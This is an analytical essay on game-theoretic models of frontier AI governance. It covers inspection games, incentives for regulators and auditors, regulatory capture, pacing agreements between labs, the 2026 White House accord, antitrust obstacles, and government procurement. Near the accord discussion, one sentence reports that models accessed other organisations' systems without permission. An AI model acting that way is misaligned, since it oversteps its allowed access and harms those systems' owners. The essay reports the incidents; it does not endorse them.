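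This last feature makes the scheme adjust to the risk without a regulator having to measure it. Ignoring the small cost of making a commitment, two committed developers earn 1 each at a setback risk of 0.6, while any pair that includes a refuser earns 0.6 each. A refuser gains nothing because its rival stops being careful too, so commitment spreads. At a risk of 0.1, the committed pair still earns 1 each but the other pairs earn 1.35 each, so refusal spreads. When the risk is very high, developers work safely even without a commitment.

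The scheme is vulnerable to developers that commit and then cut corners. At a risk of 0.6, such a developer would earn 1.2 against an honest partner if nobody punished it. Han and colleagues find that these cheats can survive if developers have to punish each other and slow themselves down as much as the offender. Punishment by an outside institution can produce results similar to those of effective punishment by peers. Han (2022) compares the regimes in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* and likewise finds that sanctions tied to a commitment reduce unsafe work in the middle range without over-regulating the low one.

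The case against strict rules is weaker for frontier AI than these results suggest, because welfare is still measured by developers' average payoff. Few people outside the labs would accept a 10% chance of a disaster for everyone in exchange for innovation. A lab that could avoid the rule by openly declining to sign it could impose that risk on everyone else.

The institution in this model also spends nothing to detect broken promises and never chooses to ignore them. Han and colleagues leave the cost of enforcement to future work.

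### Why some violations persist

A regulator can announce a minimum safety standard in advance, but it often inspects without warning. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies audits of whether companies have removed people's data from trained models. Because real audits are often unannounced, it has the company and the auditor choose at the same time. A regulator that moves first when it sets a rule can therefore lose that position when it enforces the rule.

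Economists study this problem with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. Suppose that in the two-lab race the regulator must decide whether to inspect before it knows which lab will win. An inspection lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.03, and blame lowers it by 0.15 if a lab wins below the floor without an inspection. The fine is still 0.3 and the leader is at the floor of 0.7, so the follower can overtake by going just under 0.5.

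| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower overtakes** | Follower 0.20, regulator −0.03 | Follower 0.50, regulator −0.15 |
| **Follower stays behind** | Follower 0.35, regulator −0.03 | Follower 0.35, regulator 0 |

If the follower always stays behind, inspections are a waste of money and the regulator stops making them. The follower then overtakes, which makes inspections worthwhile again, and the follower goes back to behaving. No pair of fixed choices is stable. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, meaning that each side acts at random with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options:

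- The follower is indifferent when 0.5 − 0.3 × (chance of inspection) = 0.35, so the regulator inspects half the time.
- The regulator is indifferent when 0.15 × (chance of violation) = 0.03, so the follower breaks the rule one time in five.

The chance of disaster is now 34%, compared with 30% if the follower always stayed behind. The leader still does best at the floor, where its expected payoff is 0.61. It could guarantee a win by going slightly below 0.7, but the risk of a fine would reduce its expected payoff to about 0.55.

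*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the general solution. The violation rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a violation, so it does not depend on the size of the penalty. The inspection rate is the offender's gain divided by the penalty. If the fine in the example doubles to 0.6, the regulator inspects a quarter of the time instead of half, and the follower still breaks the rule one time in five. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, halves the violation rate.

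*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which higher penalties led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but also deterred offenders more than it predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari reach a similar conclusion by simulating populations of limited size, in which citizens and inspectors imitate one another. Chance eventually leads all the citizens either to comply or to commit crimes. Universal compliance is more likely when penalties are high or barely exceed the gain from crime, and least likely when they fall in between.

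The result for very scarce inspectors is more worrying for AI, since governments have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. In that case the penalty loses its influence, and crime takes over if it was rare to begin with. With few offenders to catch, inspecting is not worthwhile, so inspectors stop and offenders multiply. But the model describes populations of imitators, and a race between two or three labs that plan ahead may go differently.

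The regulator would do better if it could commit to inspecting slightly more than half the time. The follower would then always stay behind, and the regulator would lose about 0.015 on average, half of what it loses in the mixed equilibrium. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes more generally how an inspector who can announce and commit to a probability of inspection gets full compliance and a higher payoff. A legislature could help by fixing the number of inspections in law and paying for them in advance, so that the regulator would not be tempted to stop after a quiet year.

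This works because the regulator in the example dislikes violations. Suppose it instead received a bounty of 0.15 for each violation it caught and no blame for those it missed. The violation rate would still be one in five, but the regulator would have no reason to lower it, because if it deterred every violation, it would pay for inspections and collect no bounties.

### What makes a regulator enforce

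Alalawi and colleagues examine the regulator's motives in an imitation model with populations of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In one set of their simulations, adoption is worth 4 to each of the three. Making the system safe takes 0.5 from a developer's payoff, and enforcing the rules takes 0.5 from a regulator's. Punishing an unsafe developer takes another 0.5 from the regulator and 1.5 from the developer. An unsafe system gives users a fraction ε of the usual benefit, and ε is negative if the system does more harm than good.

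If the user adopts, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4 × ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4 × ε | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose 0.5, and everyone else gets nothing.

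Enforcing the rules always leaves the regulator worse off. Punishing developers more harshly does not change this, because it adds nothing to the regulator's payoff. Without enforcement, developers build unsafe systems, which users still adopt if ε is positive and avoid if ε is negative.

One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and everyone uses AI. Enforcement is then worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, since 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3. This is the inspection game again, with populations in place of individual players. Alalawi and colleagues find that it can produce an endless cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because they have run out of offenders, and unsafe development returns.

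The other remedy depends on discerning users, who adopt AI only if its regulator has a good record of enforcement. A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its funding, which comes from adoption. Enforcement therefore pays even when every developer is safe, provided that

4 × (share of users who adopt on this condition) > 0.5.

One discerning user in eight is enough. But if enforcement costs 5, that is more than adoption can bring in, so discerning users alone can't make it worthwhile, however many there are. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier AI, because evaluators need expensive computing power and must compete with labs for experts. They recommend that governments build up their own expertise and subsidise promising evaluators.

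Users probably could not discipline regulators this well. In the version with discerning users, everyone else avoids AI. If many people used AI without checking who regulated it, a lax regulator would keep the funding they brought in. Funding that depends on adoption also fits a private auditor better than a government agency paid for by taxes, and bystanders at risk from a disaster cannot put pressure on a regulator by giving up AI, because they do not use it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) looks more closely at how users build trust over repeated dealings with a developer, but it goes back to treating regulation as a fixed punishment.

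Governments could also change how they pay auditors. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal called a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. A regulator can invest in good evaluation tools at a cost of 1, which gives it a 60% chance of detecting unsafe work, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see whether the regulator has invested before they decide how careful to be. In the most interesting case, they work safely only if it has.

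If the government offers a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught, a regulator that invests deters the companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and ends up with −1. A regulator that doesn't invest gets 0. In the long run, no regulators invest and the companies stay unsafe.

Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. Every regulator receives the 1.2 but must pay it back if it fails to catch an unsafe company. Investing in good tools now yields 0.2 and not investing yields 0, so regulators invest and companies act safely. The payment only has to exceed the cost of the tools, as long as regulators without them detect nothing. If those regulators detected half of unsafe work, they would sometimes keep the money without having invested, and the payment would have to rise to about 1.33.

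Even with these incentives, regulators do not invest when companies would be unsafe regardless. In that case a good regulator would often miss something and lose its payment, leaving it with an average payoff of about −0.57. Bova and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a much larger payment would also lead regulators to oversee low-risk technologies heavily. However, some unsafe companies remain as a result.

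The harder problem is finding out what the auditors missed. In the model the government always does, but in practice it would need its own inspectors, with the same temptation to save money when nothing seems wrong. Auditing the auditors may be easier than inspecting every lab, but if the government learns of a failure only after a disaster, taking back the payment comes too late to prevent it.

### Labs that try to change the regulator

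So far the labs have only responded to the regulator, but they can also try to influence it. If the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, the result is usually called regulatory capture.

Both labs in the two-lab example are better off with the rule, but the follower could still gain from an exemption. Once the leader has settled on a safety level of 0.7, an exempt follower could overtake it for a payoff of 0.5 instead of staying behind for 0.35. A leader that saw this coming would not choose 0.7. Real labs may have other reasons to resist the rule, such as losing income by slowing down or believing that the regulator exaggerates the risk.

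*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. Those who rated competition between developers and states put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% on average, if current practices continued. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. The estimate for governance failures was between 14% and 17%.

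Saeri and colleagues argue that these risks are connected. Competition puts a lab that takes precautions at a disadvantage, which tempts it to press for weaker regulation, so labs and regulators may both become less careful. One expert wrote that racing leads directly to more lobbying against regulation and allows large developers to set standards themselves. Another argued that firms that undermine regulation through lobbying should bear far more of the responsibility.

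The study is evidence that informed people are concerned, though they may be more worried about AI than experts in general. It did not measure lobbying or its effects. The $125 million that Leading the Future raised to oppose AI rules is more direct evidence that the industry is trying to influence regulation, though not that it has succeeded. The experts were also fairly hopeful about policy, and their estimate for competition fell to 7% with practical, cost-effective measures in place.

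AI labs can exploit several weaknesses in their regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on earlier studies of regulatory capture, points out that regulators depend on firms for expertise, that self-interest colors what firms tell them, and that what regulators learn quickly goes out of date. Companies also have much at stake in each rule, while the harm from a bad rule is spread thinly across the public. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds that concentrated industries hire former regulators and influence the wording of rules.

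The inspection game suggests that a public fight over fines may matter less than quiet changes to inspectors' access, budgets and accountability. If labs persuade the government to cut the fine from 0.3 to 0.2, the regulator inspects three quarters of the time instead of half, and the violation rate stays at 20%. If the fine fell below 0.15, no rate of inspection would deter the follower. The violation rate rises to 30% if labs restrict access to their systems and so raise the cost of an inspection from 0.03 to 0.045, or if they reduce the regulator's blame for a missed violation from 0.15 to 0.1. Once the violation rate passes one in three, the leader also does better by going below the floor.

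Governments can guarantee inspectors' funding and access in law, publish each regulator's record, and take back payments from auditors that miss violations. The largest labs sometimes want strict rules because only they can afford to comply. To counter this, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends requirements that increase with a system's capability, supervised trials for start-ups, free compliance tools, and grants for academic and non-profit developers.

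These designs can create new problems in a race. If stricter rules begin at a certain level of capability, labs may hurry to reach it before the rules take effect, or hide how close they are. They may also improve the scores the regulator watches without reducing the danger. A regulator strong enough to resist the labs could also abuse its power over them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that such a regulator might use safety reports to spy on labs' capabilities, force labs to work with intelligence services, demand secret access to their systems or punish those that fall out of political favour. A government that wants its own country's labs to win the race would have a motive for some of these abuses.

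## What a government adds when labs try to slow down together

Rules and inspectors would matter less if labs could slow down by themselves, and in September 2026 several lab leaders said they wanted to slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined his call the same day.

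Amodei calls this pacing, and his plan has three steps. Each lab would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with other countries. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

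It is less clear whether labs need a government for anything beyond legal permission to slow down together. Two models from autumn 2026 reach different results on this, mainly because labs can respond to each other's progress in only one of them.

### When two labs can hold back unaided

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and each sees what the other has done. The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. While the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms face the same hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, whichever of them is ahead.

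A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose both firms start at the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g and run no risk. If they both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), but they face the hazard λ. Racing is better for both when λ is less than that extra growth.

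The calculation changes for a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing down to the threshold's speed, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but it gives up growth of (1 − g) × α. It therefore keeps racing until λ exceeds this larger amount. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, which gives three regions:

| Hazard | Which of the two patterns is an equilibrium | Why |
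|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Both firms earn more by racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both prefer pacing, but each races if it expects the other to |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | Slowing down pays even against a rival that races |

In the middle region, both firms can keep racing even though both would do better pacing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with these values and an effective hazard of 0.9. Measured against current profits, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too, so neither firm wants to slow down first.

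A government could help here without threatening anyone. It would only have to convince each lab that the other will pace, and a public meeting with joint commitments might be enough. In the low region, meetings achieve nothing because the labs prefer to race. Threats between labs don't help there either, because a lab's threat to race forever if its rival ever speeds up sustains permanent pacing only where both labs do better by pacing than by racing.

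To get pacing in the low region, a government would have to change the labs' payoffs or make safety advance faster. If public research raised g from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs would halve, to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.4 would then be in the middle region instead of the low one.

The low region is also where a government has most reason to disagree with the labs. Firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster, so they could accept a hazard that is far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took social losses into account.

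Even when pacing is an equilibrium, labs do not reach it from every starting point. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means too much lost growth and continued exposure, so the leader keeps racing. If a government convenes the labs late, they may no longer have a reason to stop.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs use their best models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about progress late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag of length L between developing a capability and deploying it where others can see it. A firm that stops pacing can race unseen for the whole lag and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. The rival can then race too, but it no longer catches up.

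Whatever the lag, pacing fails in the low region and survives in the high one. In the middle region, it survives only if the lag is short enough. For the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61, where 1 is the time in which a racing firm's capability rises by 1. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09. Labs that see less danger therefore need to watch each other much more closely.

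Outside evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, which tests frontier models.

The two-lab example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, shows how much detection can achieve. Suppose the labs agree that the leader will win at full safety while the follower keeps its safety at 0.8 or higher. The leader's payoff would be 1 and the follower's 0.5, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 in the race. The follower is tempted to secretly lower its safety to just under 0.8 and win, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8.

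Let v be the probability that an evaluator discovers this while the leader can still respond. The agreement then collapses, the labs race as before, and the follower ends up with 0.2. It keeps the agreement if

0.8 × (1 − v) + 0.2 × v ≤ 0.5,

which means if v is at least one half. The chance of disaster then falls from 60% to zero, and no one has to pay a fine. The threat of a renewed race does the work of a fine, and it is believable because racing is what each lab would do anyway once the agreement had collapsed.

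If v is below one half, the labs gain nothing from a less ambitious agreement. The follower would break any agreement that puts the leader above 0.4, which is the leader's level in the race without an agreement. A government could make up for weak detection with a penalty. If evaluators caught only one secret dash in four, an additional fine of 0.6 would keep the follower from breaking the full agreement. Labs would find it hard to collect such a fine from each other.

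### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan is more pessimistic about what labs can do alone. The paper models a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps that share fixed for the whole period. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain.

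Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. Gan calls the fall in total hazard from each month of delay the value of a month, or V. In the baseline, V is 8.3% when the labs race, so if every lab took one month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

Suppose one lab considers arriving a month later than it otherwise would. Three things change:

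- The total hazard falls by V / N, because the lab's own research accounts for only one Nth of it.
- The lab's rewards arrive a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r.
- The lab becomes less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership, which costs it κ × (N − 1) × π / N.

In the last term, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. At Gan's κ of 0.075, a month's delay lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. Since π is one half, this reduces the lab's total expected gain by 2.5%.

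The lab accepts the delay if the fall in hazard is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With r at 0.25% a month, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or roughly 8.3%. If a common rule delays every lab by the same month, the delay is worthwhile for the labs as a group when V ≥ r, or 0.25%, about one thirty-third of what is needed in a race. The threshold is lower because every lab's hazard falls, so the whole of V counts, and no lab's odds of winning change.

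| | Share of computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab drops to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the other two | differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that restrains itself alone achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down a little but still race. By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%, so few labs would volunteer. A voluntary pledge by all three labs to keep to the slow pace would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

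These numbers are inputs and outputs of a scenario, not estimates of the risk from real labs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at a 50% research share. In a second case that starts from a 25% risk, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, which is a smaller drop in percentage points but still a large one. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs settle on a 50% share, so the calibration fails.

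Gan's model and the model by Fudenberg and Koh differ on what happens when one lab slows down alone, largely because they let labs see and do different things. A lab in Gan's model sets its pace once, so it cannot agree to slow down only if its rivals do. Gan lists this as a limit of the model. Real labs can adjust their pace, like the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they see one another's work late and incompletely. A government might only need to bring the labs together if outsiders could verify each lab's pace quickly. Otherwise, it would have to impose the pace itself.

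Gan describes one way to do without a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that the common rule sets. In practice, labs publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. A government could require publication, but it could not stop foreign rivals from reading the findings either.

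Gan imposes the common rule as a benchmark, and no government in the model weighs it against goals of its own. A real government might not want takeoff to last 51 months longer. Amodei wrote in November that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a government that feared losing this lead might tolerate a year's delay at most. In Gan's baseline, that would leave the risk at 47%. (Gan examines restraint between two countries in a separate paper.)

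In 2026, the US government seemed unlikely to go even that far. Alberto (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### The White House accord

The government brought the labs together on September 29, 2026, to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers: internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Signatories must also make sure that their models don't break into other systems. They promise to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

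In Gan's model, each lab therefore still faces the full racing hurdle. The accord can reduce risk only by changing how much safety work labs do or how well they do it. If all labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk would fall only to 53.6%, because racing faster would cancel part of the gain. The same effort under a common rule would lower it to 4.1%. The accord doesn't commit labs to 25% or any other share, so 53.6% is an optimistic estimate.

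Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs would respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

There is still a reasonable case for the accord. A drop of 21 percentage points would be a very large improvement, even if a common rule could do more. All six signatories make the same promises, so no lab has to fear that it alone will pay for audits. The accord also addresses incidents that labs have already had. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. Better controls might prevent such incidents at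 any pace of development.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the White House's four-point AI accord "a significant positive step", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord leaves room for turning its four layers into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

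Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the regular meetings could also help labs in the middle region expect restraint from one another, and that the outside auditors could shorten how long a lab can hide its progress. The auditors would have this effect only if rivals learned what they found, but the accord sends their reports to the lab's own board and does not require anyone to publish them. If the accord required publication, it might slow the race more than it could in Gan's model, where labs cannot respond to one another's progress.

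Some large technology companies also did not join the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

### Antitrust law as an obstacle made by the state

A government can also prevent the labs from slowing down together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a statute on joint research, gives only partial protection.

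Labs that agree to slow down together risk being sued. Within days of Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

In the two-lab example, the full agreement is worth 0.3 more than the race to the follower and 0.6 more to the leader. If joining exposes each lab to an expected loss of more than 0.3 from lawsuits, the follower stays out, and the chance of disaster goes back to 60%. The leader would still gain from the agreement if the expected loss were below 0.6, so it may push hardest for legal protection.

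The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The request drew criticism. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that people should be deeply suspicious of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller lab Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

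Their suspicion has some basis in the models. A lab gains from a rule that slows its rivals whether or not the rule makes anyone safer, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have modelled why firms might want regulation. But in the same models, a genuine agreement could benefit the labs and also greatly reduce the risk. A competition authority therefore can't judge whether an agreement is good for the public from the labs' self-interest alone, and would have to look at what the agreement restricts.

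Several officials think existing law already allows this. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, invited labs to bring him their concerns and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's chief lobbyist likewise saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

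However, discussing safety is much easier to defend than agreeing on speed. The 2014 statement covers information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, but it does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated as an open question whether an agreement to slow new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Gan thinks the model supports treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

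Labs might avoid the problem by slowing down without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm watches its rival and holds back for as long as the rival does. This works only if each can see the other's unreleased progress, but Mondaq advises companies to limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information and keep their decisions independent. A public agency could collect the information and publish enough of it for labs to check on one another, so they would have less need to exchange it directly.

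Competition policy also affects the race by influencing how many labs there are. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. An authority that blocked a merger to protect customers could therefore make the race more dangerous without meaning to.

### What Anthropic did and proposed in November

While these arguments continued, Anthropic slowed down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

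The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. In Gan's baseline, one lab arriving three days later would reduce the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points.

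Anthropic's other measure may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland compares the effects on two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
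|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

All of these are medians of wide distributions. The longer waiting period would have to start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model. Lifland considers it a good first step but far too short. He would prefer a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

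Anthropic's restraint might still be useful if it persuaded other labs to slow down too, but they would have to believe it was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait.

The best outside evidence for the delay is the prospectus that Anthropic was legally required to publish for its stock market listing. It had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a harsh critic, believes that something was postponed. Legislators wrote securities law to protect investors, but here it also made a lab's restraint more credible. A law that gave evaluators permanent access to every lab, which Amodei also supports, would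 do this more directly and would cover labs that have no shares to sell.

In September, Altman announced that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in, Alberto reports. Evaluators can report what they find, but someone would still have to decide whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. A lab judging its own safeguards would have a reason to be lenient, the same one it has to race, and a panel of rivals would have a reason to be strict with whichever lab was ahead. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects such decisions to be contested because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

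## The government as customer

A government can influence labs through what it buys, even if it writes no rules for them. When it buys AI systems, it decides how large a prize to offer and what a lab must do to receive it. As a customer, it is a player if it makes both decisions with the labs' likely responses in mind. In most race models, a larger prize makes labs less careful, so the effect of a contract depends heavily on its conditions.

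### A contest in which every entrant pays

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, use a race model to study public procurement and taxation. It is an all-pay contest, in which every team that enters pays for its own research but only the winner gets the prize, worth 1. A team that invests x wins with probability

a × x / (b + total investment by all teams).

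Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. Because of b, a team can fail even without a rival, and the race may end with no winner. Each unit of investment costs c. Teams want the highest chance of winning, as long as they expect at least to break even.

On average, a unit of investment earns a / (b + total investment). A team therefore breaks even only while total investment, its own and everyone else's, is no more than

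a / c − b.

Naudé and Dimitri call this the team's competition coefficient. Suppose that b is 0.2 and c is 0.5 for both teams, while a is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.3 for the weaker. Their coefficients are then 0.6 and 0.4. The stronger team invests 0.6, and the weaker team stays out because it would lose money on any investment. The stronger team has a 30% chance of winning and an expected profit of zero.

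Only the team with the highest coefficient enters, unless several are tied. Naudé and Dimitri find this reassuring, since a race with few teams should be easier to control. They counted about half a dozen serious contenders in 2018. But the result depends on the teams' goals. If the stronger team maximised profit instead, it would invest only 0.2 when alone, leaving room for the weaker team. In equilibrium, the stronger team would then invest 0.15 and the weaker 0.25. A lab that answers to shareholders may therefore face rivals that a lab determined to win would have deterred.

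A larger prize raises investment. If a government contract made winning worth 1.5 instead of 1, the stronger team would invest 1.0 instead of 0.6, and its chance of winning would rise from 30% to 33%. A second prize for an advanced but not dominant AI has a similar effect. If that prize is worth 0.4 and the team has at most a 50% chance of getting it, its investment also rises to 1.0.

Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments offer such a second prize through procurement. They expect this to improve the quality of research and raise how much a team must spend to compete. A procurement contract could also require developers to build in constraints, such as limits on an AI's autonomy, and could bring them into a joint project. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that this would in essence nationalise the technology.

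They would combine procurement with a tax on the winner that rises with how "unfriendly" its AI is. In the example, a tax of 25% would cut the stronger team's investment from 0.6 to 0.4, and a tax of 75% would keep that team from entering. The two policies have opposite effects on investment, so the combination makes sense only if the government can tell a friendly AI from an unfriendly one and pay or tax accordingly. A tax collected after someone has built a disastrous AI would also come too late.

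The case for a second prize is weaker than the case for conditions. Teams in the model choose how much to spend but not how careful to be, so the model doesn't show that more spending makes AI safer. Naudé and Dimitri themselves note that a second prize makes a dominant AI more likely, which makes public control more urgent. The modeller also sets the prize and the tax, so the government is still a parameter.

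### A contract in the two-lab race

The two-lab example does include a choice of safety level. The lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and without a contract the leader can hold a safety level of 0.4. Suppose the government offers a contract worth 0.5 to whichever lab wins. A safe win is now worth 1.5, while a lab that loses to a safe rival still gets 0.5. The follower overtakes when

(s − 0.2) × 1.5 > 0.5 × s,

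so the highest safety level the leader can hold is 0.2 × 1.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%. The leader's expected payoff goes up slightly, from 0.4 to 0.45, and the follower's drops from 0.2 to 0.15. A contract worth 1 would lower the safety level to about 0.27. No contract could push it below 0.2, because the follower would then have to take no precautions at all to get ahead, and its AI would be certain to cause a disaster.

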